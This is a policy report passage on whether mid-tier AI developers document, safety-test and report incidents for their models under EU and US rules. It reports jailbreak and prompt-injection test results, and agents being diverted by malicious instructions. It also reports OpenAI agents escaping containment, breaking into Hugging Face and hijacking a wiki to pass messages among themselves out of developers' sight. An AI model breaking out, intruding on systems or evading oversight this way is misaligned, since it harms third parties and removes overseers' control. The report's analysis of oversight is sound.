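Companies also choose whether to sign, so any difference between signers and non-signers may have existed beforehand. IBM, WRITER and Amazon sell mainly to other businesses, and the index found that such companies disclose much more than those that sell to consumers. These three may have been more willing to sign because they already had much of the paperwork their customers wanted. Conversely, a company that considers its data a trade secret has reason both to disclose little and not to sign.

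Signing may even relieve some of the pressure to publish. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, where they can regularly discuss problems with the regulator. The office sent its first formal letters mostly to companies with which it had no informal contact. IBM may have been able to explain its missing summaries in a meeting, while a developer in Hangzhou with no representative in Europe would have been more likely to get a formal request backed by a possible fine.

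## Do mid-tier developers evaluate their models for safety?

Mid-tier developers have published far less about safety evaluation than about their training data. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on how they manage AI risks, covers four of them: Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. None had described a test of its latest model for dangerous abilities. They may have run tests and kept the results private, but governments and outside researchers who tested several mid-tier models found weak safeguards.

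### What a serious evaluation involves

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. The developer first decides what level of ability would be concerning. Testers then try to get the best performance they can out of the model, a process called elicitation, by giving it software tools, plenty of time and several attempts at each task. They often use a version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, because the ordinary version's refusals might hide abilities that an attacker could find a way to use.

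A test score means little without a comparison. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on troubleshooting 52 laboratory procedures and compared its answers with those of 12 scientists with PhDs. A scientist at the 80th percentile of that group scored 36.4%, so a model could beat most of the scientists while getting most of the answers wrong. Anthropic asked nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to test Claude Opus 4.7. They found it good at synthesizing published research but weaker at tasks that needed a new approach.

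Misuse resistance needs separate tests. Testers ask the public version for harmful help, often wording the request to get around the safeguards (a jailbreak). If the model carries out tasks on a computer as an agent, they also hide malicious instructions in a web page or email to see whether it follows them. A less capable model can easily do worse on these tests than a more capable one.

Outside testers may catch problems that a developer's own staff miss or would rather not report. OpenAI gave the American and British governments' AI institutes and several specialist organisations access to early versions of GPT-5.5 for up to three weeks. Their independence was limited because OpenAI offered to pay them and had the final say over which findings went into its release document.

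Even the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each got only a C+ for risk assessment in the Index. None of the nine companies it covers reported either an independent review of its safety evaluations for the model in question or a controlled trial comparing what people could do with and without that model's help.

### Most of the cost is staff

The Future Society estimates that evaluation costs about €463,500 per model, at least fifteen times its estimate for the documents. Nearly all of that pays for people. Running an existing test can cost very little, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute.

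One of the institute's tests simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, one run costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The institute usually averages the results of ten runs, which would cost about $12 for V4-Pro.

Those prices don't include the cost of the experts who built the simulated network or the staff who decide what a score means. A developer can avoid some of that cost by using public tests, such as Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into an attack. Biology tests are harder to run cheaply, because the most informative ones need specialists and sometimes a laboratory. A small company could therefore probably run basic hacking tests for far less than The Future Society's total, but it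 probably couldn't run a programme like OpenAI's for that little.

### What the release documents report

The table compares the four mid-tier developers in the Index with three larger American companies. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

| Developer and model | Dangerous abilities tested | Outside testing before release | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
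| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, deception | Government institutes and specialist organisations | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Biology and chemistry, hacking, loss of control | Specialist companies | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, deception | Not specified | D− |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None reported | None reported | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None reported | None reported | F |
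| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None reported | None reported | F |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details given | None commissioned | F |

Z.ai indicated that it had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety tests, but it didn't describe the tests. Its technical report gives GLM-5's score on CyberGym, a public test of finding flaws in real software, as evidence of the model's skill. Z.ai could have used the same score as part of a safety evaluation, without running the test again, by setting a level at which it would add safeguards or delay the release.

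The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its seven reviewers graded by judgement, so the difference between a D− and an F doesn't mean much. The lack of reported tests is a more solid finding because anyone can check the documents, but it doesn't prove that the companies ran no tests. All four could have described unpublished work in the institute's survey, but only Z.ai replied, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. China requires safety assessments before a chatbot's public launch, though no binding national rule there explicitly covers the dangers OpenAI tested for.

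Larger companies also often report few details about their evaluations. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that developers usually disclosed some evaluations but said too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Mistral's silence is the most surprising, because it probably has a legal duty to test. Epoch AI estimates that its older model, Mistral Large 2, passed the EU's compute threshold for systemic-risk models. Mistral Large 3 came out in December 2025, four months after the duties began. If Large 3 is a systemic-risk model, Mistral must evaluate it, and as a signatory of the whole Code of Practice it has agreed to report the results to the AI Office. It may have done so privately, since neither the Act nor the Code requires it to publish the full results.

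That makes safety evaluation much harder to track than training-content summaries. A market-access rule could lead Mistral to test a model and fix a fault, and customers in Kenya would get the repaired model. But nobody outside Mistral and the AI Office could confirm that this had happened.

The Index also can't show how developers responded to enforcement, because its evidence ends two months before the Commission gained the power to fine them. DeepSeek published its risk policy even later. The policy promises assessments of future models, but it came seven months after V4's release.

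### Who kept the Seoul promise?

The Index leaves out Cohere, Moonshot, MiniMax and every Korean developer. An earlier pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, covers four of these companies: Cohere, MiniMax and Korea's Naver and Samsung. Sixteen companies agreed to it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would test for severe risks and what it would do if it found one. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes the commitments as voluntary. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish, but none risked losing access to a market by missing the deadline.

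Four more companies joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also keeps a list of who has published. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. All eight large American technology and AI companies had one: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The other 12 signatories had a much weaker record:

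- Cohere, the American start-up Magic, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates had published a framework;
- IBM and Samsung had published only partial equivalents;
- Mistral, the American company Inflection AI, the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute and three Chinese developers (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, now called Z.ai) had published none.

Only a third of the signatories outside the eight large companies had kept the promise ten months after the deadline. Of the seven from Asia, including two from the Emirates, only Naver and G42 had kept it. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in June 2026, two years after promising one.

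Mistral and MiniMax have both published the training-content summaries that the EU requires on pain of a fine, but neither had published the safety framework it had voluntarily promised. This suggests that the threat of a fine matters, but the comparison is imperfect because a summary describes work already done, whereas a framework commits the developer to future tests and perhaps to holding back a product. Even a law might have produced fewer frameworks than summaries.

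Cohere and Naver show that a pledge can be enough to get some smaller companies to publish a safety framework, though both may have had other reasons, such as reassuring business customers. Samsung and Naver are both South Korean and signed the same pledge, but only Naver published a full framework, so their national setting doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek never signed but published a risk policy in December 2026.

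A framework is also only a plan, so Cohere's is evidence that the company has thought about testing, but it doesn't show what Cohere tested before it released a particular model. METR says that including a document in its index doesn't mean it endorses the contents.

### What government testers found

Governments have run some of the missing evaluations. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, reported on three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on it were about 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

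CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese models. Its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates", and part of its job is to assess the AI of countries it calls adversaries. But the difference between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by a slightly unfair choice of tests. Other testers have also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 hacking and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

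UK AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which sometimes refused a hacking task but usually complied after the testers asked again a few times. These tests don't show whether DeepSeek's safeguards had improved since 2025, because CAISI had measured how often the models refused, while UK AISI was measuring ability and treated a refusal as an obstacle.

CAISI's own evaluation of V4 covered only ability, but it shows the risk of relying on a developer's choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) judged it to be eight months behind, using a set of tests that was fixed in advance and included private ones. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, so the difference probably comes from the choice of tests rather than false figures. A developer could also make a model look safer than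 it is by choosing favorable tests.

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available online on 16 July 2026. A week later, before Moonshot's planned release of the weights, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about halfway on average, while the strongest models got nearly to the end. But it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Their simulation had no defenders, so a real company might be harder to attack.

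The agencies had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, so the assessment doesn't show that K3's safeguards were worse than American ones. It also gave Moonshot no legal reason to delay the release. Moonshot has since released the weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

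A developer might be able to confine a safety practice to one market, because the same model weights can behave differently in different languages. In an earlier evaluation, from December 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese government positions about 26% of the time when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% of the time in English. A developer might likewise train a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably in French and German and put less effort into Swahili, although refusals tend to carry over between languages to some extent.

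### How far behind are these models at hacking?

The gap in ability matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on its hacking tests. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its combined index of hacking tests. Epoch AI and UK AISI used different tests, so this doesn't necessarily mean the gap had widened since July. UK AISI had also warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would soon match the big improvement two closed models had shown in April.

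By either estimate, mid-tier models reach each level of hacking ability within months of the leading models, but this delay doesn't measure their safeguards. When a closed model reaches a dangerous level, its developer can monitor customers and ban those who misuse it, but a downloadable model that reaches that level half a year later lacks those protections unless whoever runs it adds them.

### Why do developers report so little?

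Most mid-tier models are well below the compute thresholds in American state laws, and many are probably below the EU's too. Developers whose models are below both have no duty under either set of rules to run the tests in the Index. According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies that publish fuller frameworks expanded them as the EU and American deadlines approached. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs well before those laws applied, so the laws explain the later additions better than the original decision to publish.

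The legal duty to evaluate may also cover more models than developers' silence suggests. It probably covers Mistral Large 3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but may use only a small share of them at a time. If Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using about 111 billion parameters (4%) at a time would be enough to put K3 over the EU threshold. So Moonshot may well have to give the AI Office an evaluation.

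Cost is a weaker explanation, at least for basic tests. Alibaba could afford any of the tests that OpenAI ran, yet it reported none for Qwen 3.5 Max. The start-ups Cohere and Magic both found the money to write a framework. METR also offers developers behind the frontier a free example, its "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", listed in METR's *Published company policies*. Cost probably explains why small companies don't pay for laboratory trials or several teams of outside testers, but not why a company that runs dozens of coding benchmarks reports no results on misuse.

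Some developers may also think that a weaker model needs less testing. The Future of Life Institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. DeepSeek's new policy reflects a similar assumption, since it doesn't require committee approval for models weaker than the best open-weight ones. The EU's Code also reflects a version of this reasoning. A signatory normally has to bring in independent evaluators for a systemic-risk model, but it can skip them if it shows that the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process.

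The argument has some merit, because a weaker model adds little to what criminals can do if they can already use a better one. But the better model's developer may refuse their requests or close their accounts, so the most useful model for them may be a weaker one with poor safeguards. Epoch AI also reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Those users were at risk even though better models existed.

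A developer also needs some testing to know that its model is too weak to be harmful. General benchmarks are a poor substitute because a model can be further behind in one field than in another. Epoch AI put the average gap across all abilities at four months in May, while the gap in hacking was six to seven months in October. A developer that relied on the general figure would have overestimated its model's hacking ability, and it could just as easily underestimate its model's ability in biology.

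The lack of an enforced duty and the belief that weaker models are safe probably explain more of the silence than cost does. The two also reinforce each other. A company that thinks its model is harmless has little reason to test it unless a regulator requires it, and a law that exempts models below a compute threshold makes that belief easier to hold. Cheaper tests would help developers that already want to run them, but would do little to persuade Alibaba, which could already afford them.

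## Do mid-tier developers report incidents?

No AI incident report from a mid-tier developer seems to have become public, and AI laws require few of these companies to file one. Their models may still have caused harm. Authorities keep most reports confidential, and a developer can report only what it notices.

### Who must report what, and how fast

A reporting duty specifies what counts as an incident, who must report it, to which authority and by when. The table compares the main AI rules with the GDPR's duty to report data breaches.

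| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Are mid-tier developers covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Serious incident | Model provider to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Only those with a systemic-risk model |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Serious incident | Provider of the system to a national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Only if they also sell such a system |
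| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Hardly any |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Large frontier developer to the state | 72 hours | Hardly any |
| GDPR | Personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Organisation responsible for the data to a data-protection authority | 72 hours | Yes |

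Mistral probably has a reporting duty in the EU, and Moonshot may have one too, because their largest models may be in the systemic-risk tier. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Code gives a developer five days to report a cybersecurity breach. It allows fifteen when an incident has seriously harmed people's health or rights, or has badly damaged property or the environment.

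California's definition is narrower. The National Law Review describes four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in injury or death; loss of control of a model with the same result; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. A California Assembly analysis describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An AI-assisted attack that closed a hospital's booking system for a week without injuring anyone probably wouldn't qualify.

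A developer covered by the California law must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. Companies that the law doesn't cover can still use the state's confidential online portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes as open to both developers and the public.

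In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and set baseline standards for all AI companies (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These are only proposals, and a broad reporting duty is hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable incident.

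The EU rules have features that would help a small company report incidents. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that providers of high-risk systems can send an incomplete first report and finish it later. For systemic-risk models, the Commission has published a reporting template and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

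### A hospital, a model and no report

A hypothetical developer in Milan has revenue of €40 million a year and a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Criminals pay for access to the model and use it to break into the booking system of a hospital in Antwerp. They copy patient records, and the hospital cancels two days of appointments. Three weeks later an engineer in Milan finds the attack in the company's logs.

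By then the hospital should have notified Belgium's data-protection authority of the stolen records. If the disruption was significant, the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, would also have required it to warn Belgium's cybersecurity centre within 24 hours. But the hospital knows only that someone broke in, so it can't tell either authority which AI model the criminals used.

The developer knows its model had a role in the attack, but no AI law requires it to tell anyone. The model is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and the developer isn't selling a high-risk system. Its compute and revenue are too low for the California and New York laws to apply. Two Belgian authorities learn of the attack, but no authority learns of the model's role unless the developer volunteers the information.

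The outcome would be different if a recruitment company used the same model to build a tool for screening job applicants, and the tool unlawfully rejected disabled people. Once the high-risk rules apply, an employer that suspected a problem would have to tell the recruitment company, according to Agent Liability EU, a compliance website. The recruitment company would then have to report the breach of fundamental-rights law to a national authority. The developer in Milan would still not have to report anything, though the authority's investigation might lead to the developer.

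### The known reports come from OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company notified the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in but may not require reports of future incidents. One problem is that the duty applies only once a model is on the EU market. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. The Commission is investigating incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

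Public reports conflict even about which incidents OpenAI has reported. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a disused German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 times, partly to pass messages to one another. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* cites a European Commission spokesman who confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent a report about the incident. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that the company had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki takeover. Both outlets had spoken to the Commission, so one of them probably misunderstood it.

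If OpenAI did report the wiki, it may have done more than the law required. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that nobody died and that critical infrastructure kept running. The Commission also told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another episode, in which its agents allegedly looked for ways to exploit RubyGems, a public software registry. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm the allegation.

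Outside researchers discovered the agents on the wiki. TNW points out that a reporting system is weak if it depends on the developer noticing first. A mid-tier developer with fewer people watching its models would probably miss more incidents.

DeepSeek has had at least one incident that outsiders found first. In January 2025 the security company Wiz discovered that DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. The database contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats, and DeepSeek secured it after Wiz got in touch. This was a data leak rather than a model malfunction, so it would more likely fall under privacy law than under the AI Act.

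### What can anyone infer from silence?

California's official figures won't show whether mid-tier developers report incidents. Starting in 2027, the state must produce a yearly summary of the incident reports it has reviewed, but the law requires it to combine the figures and remove names. The law also exempts individual reports from public-records requests. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls on California to make sure that the government itself receives enough information about serious incidents.

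Public databases have a different weakness when they rely on news coverage, as the OECD's incident monitor does. One of its entries, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), has a summary written by AI. Journalists write far more about OpenAI than about Cohere or LG AI Research, so a count of incidents by developer would partly reflect press attention.

A rough calculation shows how little silence proves:

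public reports = incidents × share noticed × share reported × share made public

Suppose a developer has ten reportable incidents a year. It notices half of them and reports 60% of those, and one report in ten becomes public. The public would then hear of 0.3 incidents a year, or about one every three years. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company with frequent problems could easily go a year without a public report.

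Silence is even weaker evidence when a developer has no duty to report. It can't show that the company broke a rule, and it reveals almost nothing about how safe the company's models are. But there is no known example of a mid-tier developer reporting AI incidents where the law doesn't require it, and such reporting would show that the practice was spreading.

### What happened with data breaches

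The law firm DLA Piper, which surveys European data-protection authorities every year, counted about 281,000 breach notifications under the GDPR between May 2018 and January 2021. In the year to January 2025, organisations filed about 363 a day.

The totals varied widely between countries. By January 2021, the Netherlands had received about 66,500 notifications and Germany about 77,700. Italy, with more than three times the population of the Netherlands, had received about 3,500. The Netherlands had received roughly 65 times as many per person as Italy.

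Dutch organisations can't have lost data 65 times as often as those in the other country. A national law had required them to report breaches since 2016, so many were used to doing it, and authorities and lawyers in the two countries may also have interpreted "risk" differently. The GDPR's wording was the same in both countries, so the difference in reporting suggests that a market-access rule on incidents could also produce very uneven reporting.

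Company size also matters, partly because a company has to detect a problem before it can report one. The British government's 2025 *Cyber Security Breaches Survey* found that 74% of large businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 43% of all businesses, most of which are small. Small companies have fewer staff looking for intruders, though criminals may also prefer large targets.

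Some companies keep quiet about serious attacks they detect. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that listed American companies disclosed with attacks that the companies withheld but others later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was uncovered. The researchers concluded that managers tended to withhold the more severe attacks. The study covers disclosures to investors, so its findings may not fully apply to confidential reports to a regulator.

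The GDPR has no minimum company size for reporting a breach, unlike the AI laws, which have compute and revenue thresholds. The GDPR's record suggests that many small model providers would report serious incidents if the EU required every provider to, though probably not all would, and not equally in every country.

### Why reporting spreads less than documentation

A developer gains little business by filing an incident report because few customers see it. By contrast, customers who have read a training-content summary for one model may come to expect one for the next. Incident reporting is also the easiest of the three practices to confine to one market.

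Developers' domestic rules further reduce the EU's influence. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A Chinese developer may therefore already have a system for reporting what the Chinese government wants to know, and has no obvious reason to send the same information to other governments.

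Reporting can also expose a company to lawsuits. A company that volunteers a report where the law doesn't require one may give evidence to people who want to sue. The Commission says a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but that assurance doesn't bind a court in California. Where the law does require reports, companies have a legal reason to file them. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, warns that companies which break the AI Act's reporting rules for high-risk systems risk fines and civil claims from users.

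OpenAI's experience shows that reporting incidents and withholding details both carry legal risk. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the company allegedly told the state attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general cited that figure in a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 and accused the company of refusing to give details of the incidents. A smaller developer's lawyers could conclude either that OpenAI should have reported everything or that it should never have disclosed the losses of control.

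### Contracts and insurance

Customers and insurers can require incident reports even where no AI law requires them. American defence contracts require suppliers to report cyberattacks on certain systems within 72 hours and to include the same requirement in many of their subcontracts. Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data for a customer must tell the customer promptly about a breach, and businesses routinely write this into their contracts. Cyber insurers commonly require prompt notice of an incident as a condition of paying a claim.

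Reporting requirements set by customers and insurers are good precedents for getting small companies to report incidents, because losing a customer or insurance cover hurts a company at once, while a regulator might take years to impose a fine. But these requirements cover hacked networks and stolen data, and a criminal can get help from a model without anyone hacking its developer. A business that wanted to hear about such misuse would have to ask developers specifically to report it.

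The information would also go to the customer or the insurer, who may have no reason to pass it on. In the Antwerp case, the hospital was never the Milan developer's customer, so no contract between them would have required a warning. The developer's insurer might well have been the first outsider to hear about the model if the developer feared the hospital would sue.

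## What happens when model weights can be downloaded?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of its control over the model, and regulators lose some of theirs. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but people who have already downloaded it keep a working copy. The developer may have earned nothing from those people, so it loses little revenue without them. Meta and the Chinese technology group Tencent released models under licences that excluded Europe. Both have since released newer open-weight models without that exclusion and published training-content summaries for them.

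### Less to block, and no way to recall it

In the four-option model, a developer with no profit in Europe has R = 0. Complying then always costs more than leaving, and the developer can leave by adding as little as one line to its licence. Few companies are in exactly that position, because many that give away weights also sell access to the same model. Tencent (2026) released its Hy3 language model as a free download in July and also sells access to it, from about $0.13 per million input tokens on one platform. A regulator could block that paid service in Europe, and Tencent would lose income, but its customers could still run the same weights on a European company's computers.

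Model weights are easy to copy and keep, and an order to Meta or Tencent would not delete the copies that others hold. The smaller of the two compressed versions in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* is a 16.8-gigabyte file that fits on a high-end home graphics card and runs without an internet connection. NVIDIA (2026) offered the same model worldwide on its own platform from 10 August, the day Meta released it. Other Hugging Face users store copies of Tencent's *Hy3*, and one re-upload of Tencent's Hunyuan 3D 2.0 model still carries the company's *Usage and Legal Notices* (2025).

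The website that hosts a model isn't normally responsible for documenting it. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the provider. But a host can block a region. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, quotes a Hugging Face notice that Meta had disallowed access to some Llama 3.2 models in the EU. Such a block stops casual downloads but doesn't stop anyone from getting a copy elsewhere.

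Open weights affect the three safety practices differently. When a developer documents and tests its model before release, everyone who downloads it benefits, in any country. Releasing a safer version only in Europe would be pointless, because people anywhere could soon copy either version.

Downloadable weights weaken incident reporting the most. Meta explains in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what people type into a downloaded Llama model or what the model produces. If the criminals in the Antwerp example had run the model on their own computers, the engineer in Milan would have had no logs to search.

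### Licences that exclude Europe

Tencent's licence for its image generator, Hunyuan Image 3.0, "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea" (Tencent, 2025). The company had used the same words in its licences for a video model in December 2024 and for Hunyuan 3D 2.0 in January 2025 (Tencent, 2025).

The image generator's licence covers output as well as the model. A designer in Tokyo may use it to make a picture, but the licence forbids displaying that picture in Paris. Anyone who passes the model on must attach the same restriction. Such terms have confused users. In *Hunyuan License*, a forum post about the video model, Arunderan asks whether someone living in the EU may put a video made with it on YouTube.

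The exclusion in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is narrower. It denies individuals and companies based in the EU a licence only for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Europeans may still use products that contain these models. According to Meta's FAQ, a company based outside the EU may sell such products there and have its European staff work on them. A company in Boston can therefore sell customers in Lyon a photo assistant that a Lyon company isn't licensed to build with Llama 4.

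### Privacy law or the AI Act?

Neither licence gives a reason for leaving out Europe. In Meta's case, the timing suggests that the reason was privacy law. In July 2024 the company told Axios that it would withhold its multimodal models from the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. Axios reported that the problem was how to train on Europeans' data under the GDPR, rather than the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models would not take effect for another year.

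Meta's chatbot ran into similar trouble. McKay, in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*, reports that it reached Europe only after a long standoff with privacy authorities, and that Meta had not trained it on EU users' data. According to ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 Model Card*, Meta trained Llama 4 partly on public Instagram and Facebook posts and on people's conversations with the chatbot.

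The AI Act also treats text-only and multimodal models the same, so a company trying to avoid the Act would have had little reason to exclude only its multimodal models. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* nonetheless infers that the Act's transparency requirements seem to have motivated the exclusion. Those requirements were only months away when Llama 4 came out, so they may have contributed, but Llama 3.2 already had the same exclusion.

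Tencent's reason is harder to work out, because neither privacy law nor the AI Act fully explains which countries it excluded. Privacy law could explain the exclusion of Britain, whose law derives from the GDPR, and South Korea, whose law the European Commission has recognised as adequate. But the Commission has also recognised Japan's law, and Tencent did not exclude Japan. The AI Act could explain the exclusion of South Korea, which has an AI law of its own, but Britain has nothing similar.

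Tencent Cloud tells customers of its AI services to comply with the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. This shows that Tencent's lawyers have been following both laws, but the terms cover different products from the Hunyuan licences. Tencent may have been worried about both privacy law and AI law.

### Tencent and Meta return

Tencent released *Hy3 preview* under its own licence on 23 April 2026. It released the finished model on 6 July under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no regional limits. On a discussion page for *Hy3*, users in the EU thanked Tencent for listening to feedback and removing a licence that had barred them from using the model. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that the earlier restrictions had hindered adoption.

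The Apache 2.0 license probably also made it easier for Tencent to comply with European rules. Hy3 uses 21 billion parameters at a time, so by the usual rule of thumb Tencent would have had to train it on about 79 trillion tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold. Below that threshold, Tencent should need little more than a copyright policy and a training-content summary because of the open-source exemption.

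Tencent's older licence would probably not have qualified for the exemption. The version for Hunyuan Image 3.0 excludes three markets, forbids using the model to improve a competing one, and requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* objects to Llama 4 on similar grounds, because its licence excludes Europeans.

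Hy3's summary appeared on AIAL's list only after August, so unless the researchers overlooked an earlier document, Tencent returned to the European market before publishing one. User demand is therefore the more likely reason for its return, though the start of enforcement may explain the summary.

Tencent has not changed the terms for all its older models. The Hugging Face page for Hunyuan 3D 2.0 still has Tencent's *Usage and Legal Notices* (2025), which refer users to the licence that excludes the EU.

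Meta also switched to Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The model handles images, and Meta's model card lists information from Meta products among the training data. So Meta apparently no longer saw image handling or training on its product data as a reason to keep a model out of Europe. Meta has said it will release the weights of a more capable model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

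Meta's FAQ still applies the EU restriction to multimodal versions of Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. AIAL has found training-content summaries for three Muse models but none for the Llama models, which are old enough not to need them until August 2027.

Meta and Tencent could both have afforded the EU's paperwork, so legal risk explains their exclusion of Europe better than compliance costs do. A small developer might exclude Europe for either reason, and without a business there it would have less reason to lift the exclusion later.

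### Who is responsible for an excluded model?

A licence can free a developer from the EU's duties for model providers even if its model reaches the EU market. Suppose a company in Tokyo builds an app around an American model and sells the app in Spain. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model is then on the EU market even if its developer never offered it there. The developer is normally the provider and has to document the model. But if it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the model's use in products meant for Europe, the company in Tokyo becomes the provider instead.

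Tencent's older licence probably meets that test. A company that brought Hunyuan Image 3.0 into Europe would have to summarise training data it had never seen, and would also break Tencent's licence. Few companies would knowingly do both, so this part of the guidelines is more likely to keep such models out of European products than to get anyone to document them.

Llama 4's exclusion probably fails the test, because Meta expressly allows companies outside the EU to sell products containing the model in the EU. Meta would then still be the provider. If Meta wrote the exclusion to escape the AI Act, it left a large gap. But its lawyers couldn't have known exactly what the test would require, because the Commission published its guidelines about three months after Llama 4 came out.

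Some copies may have no provider. Someone in the EU who downloads an excluded model for private use isn't supplying it to anyone. The Commission's examples also don't cover a hobbyist who uploads another company's excluded model from a personal account without building it into a product.

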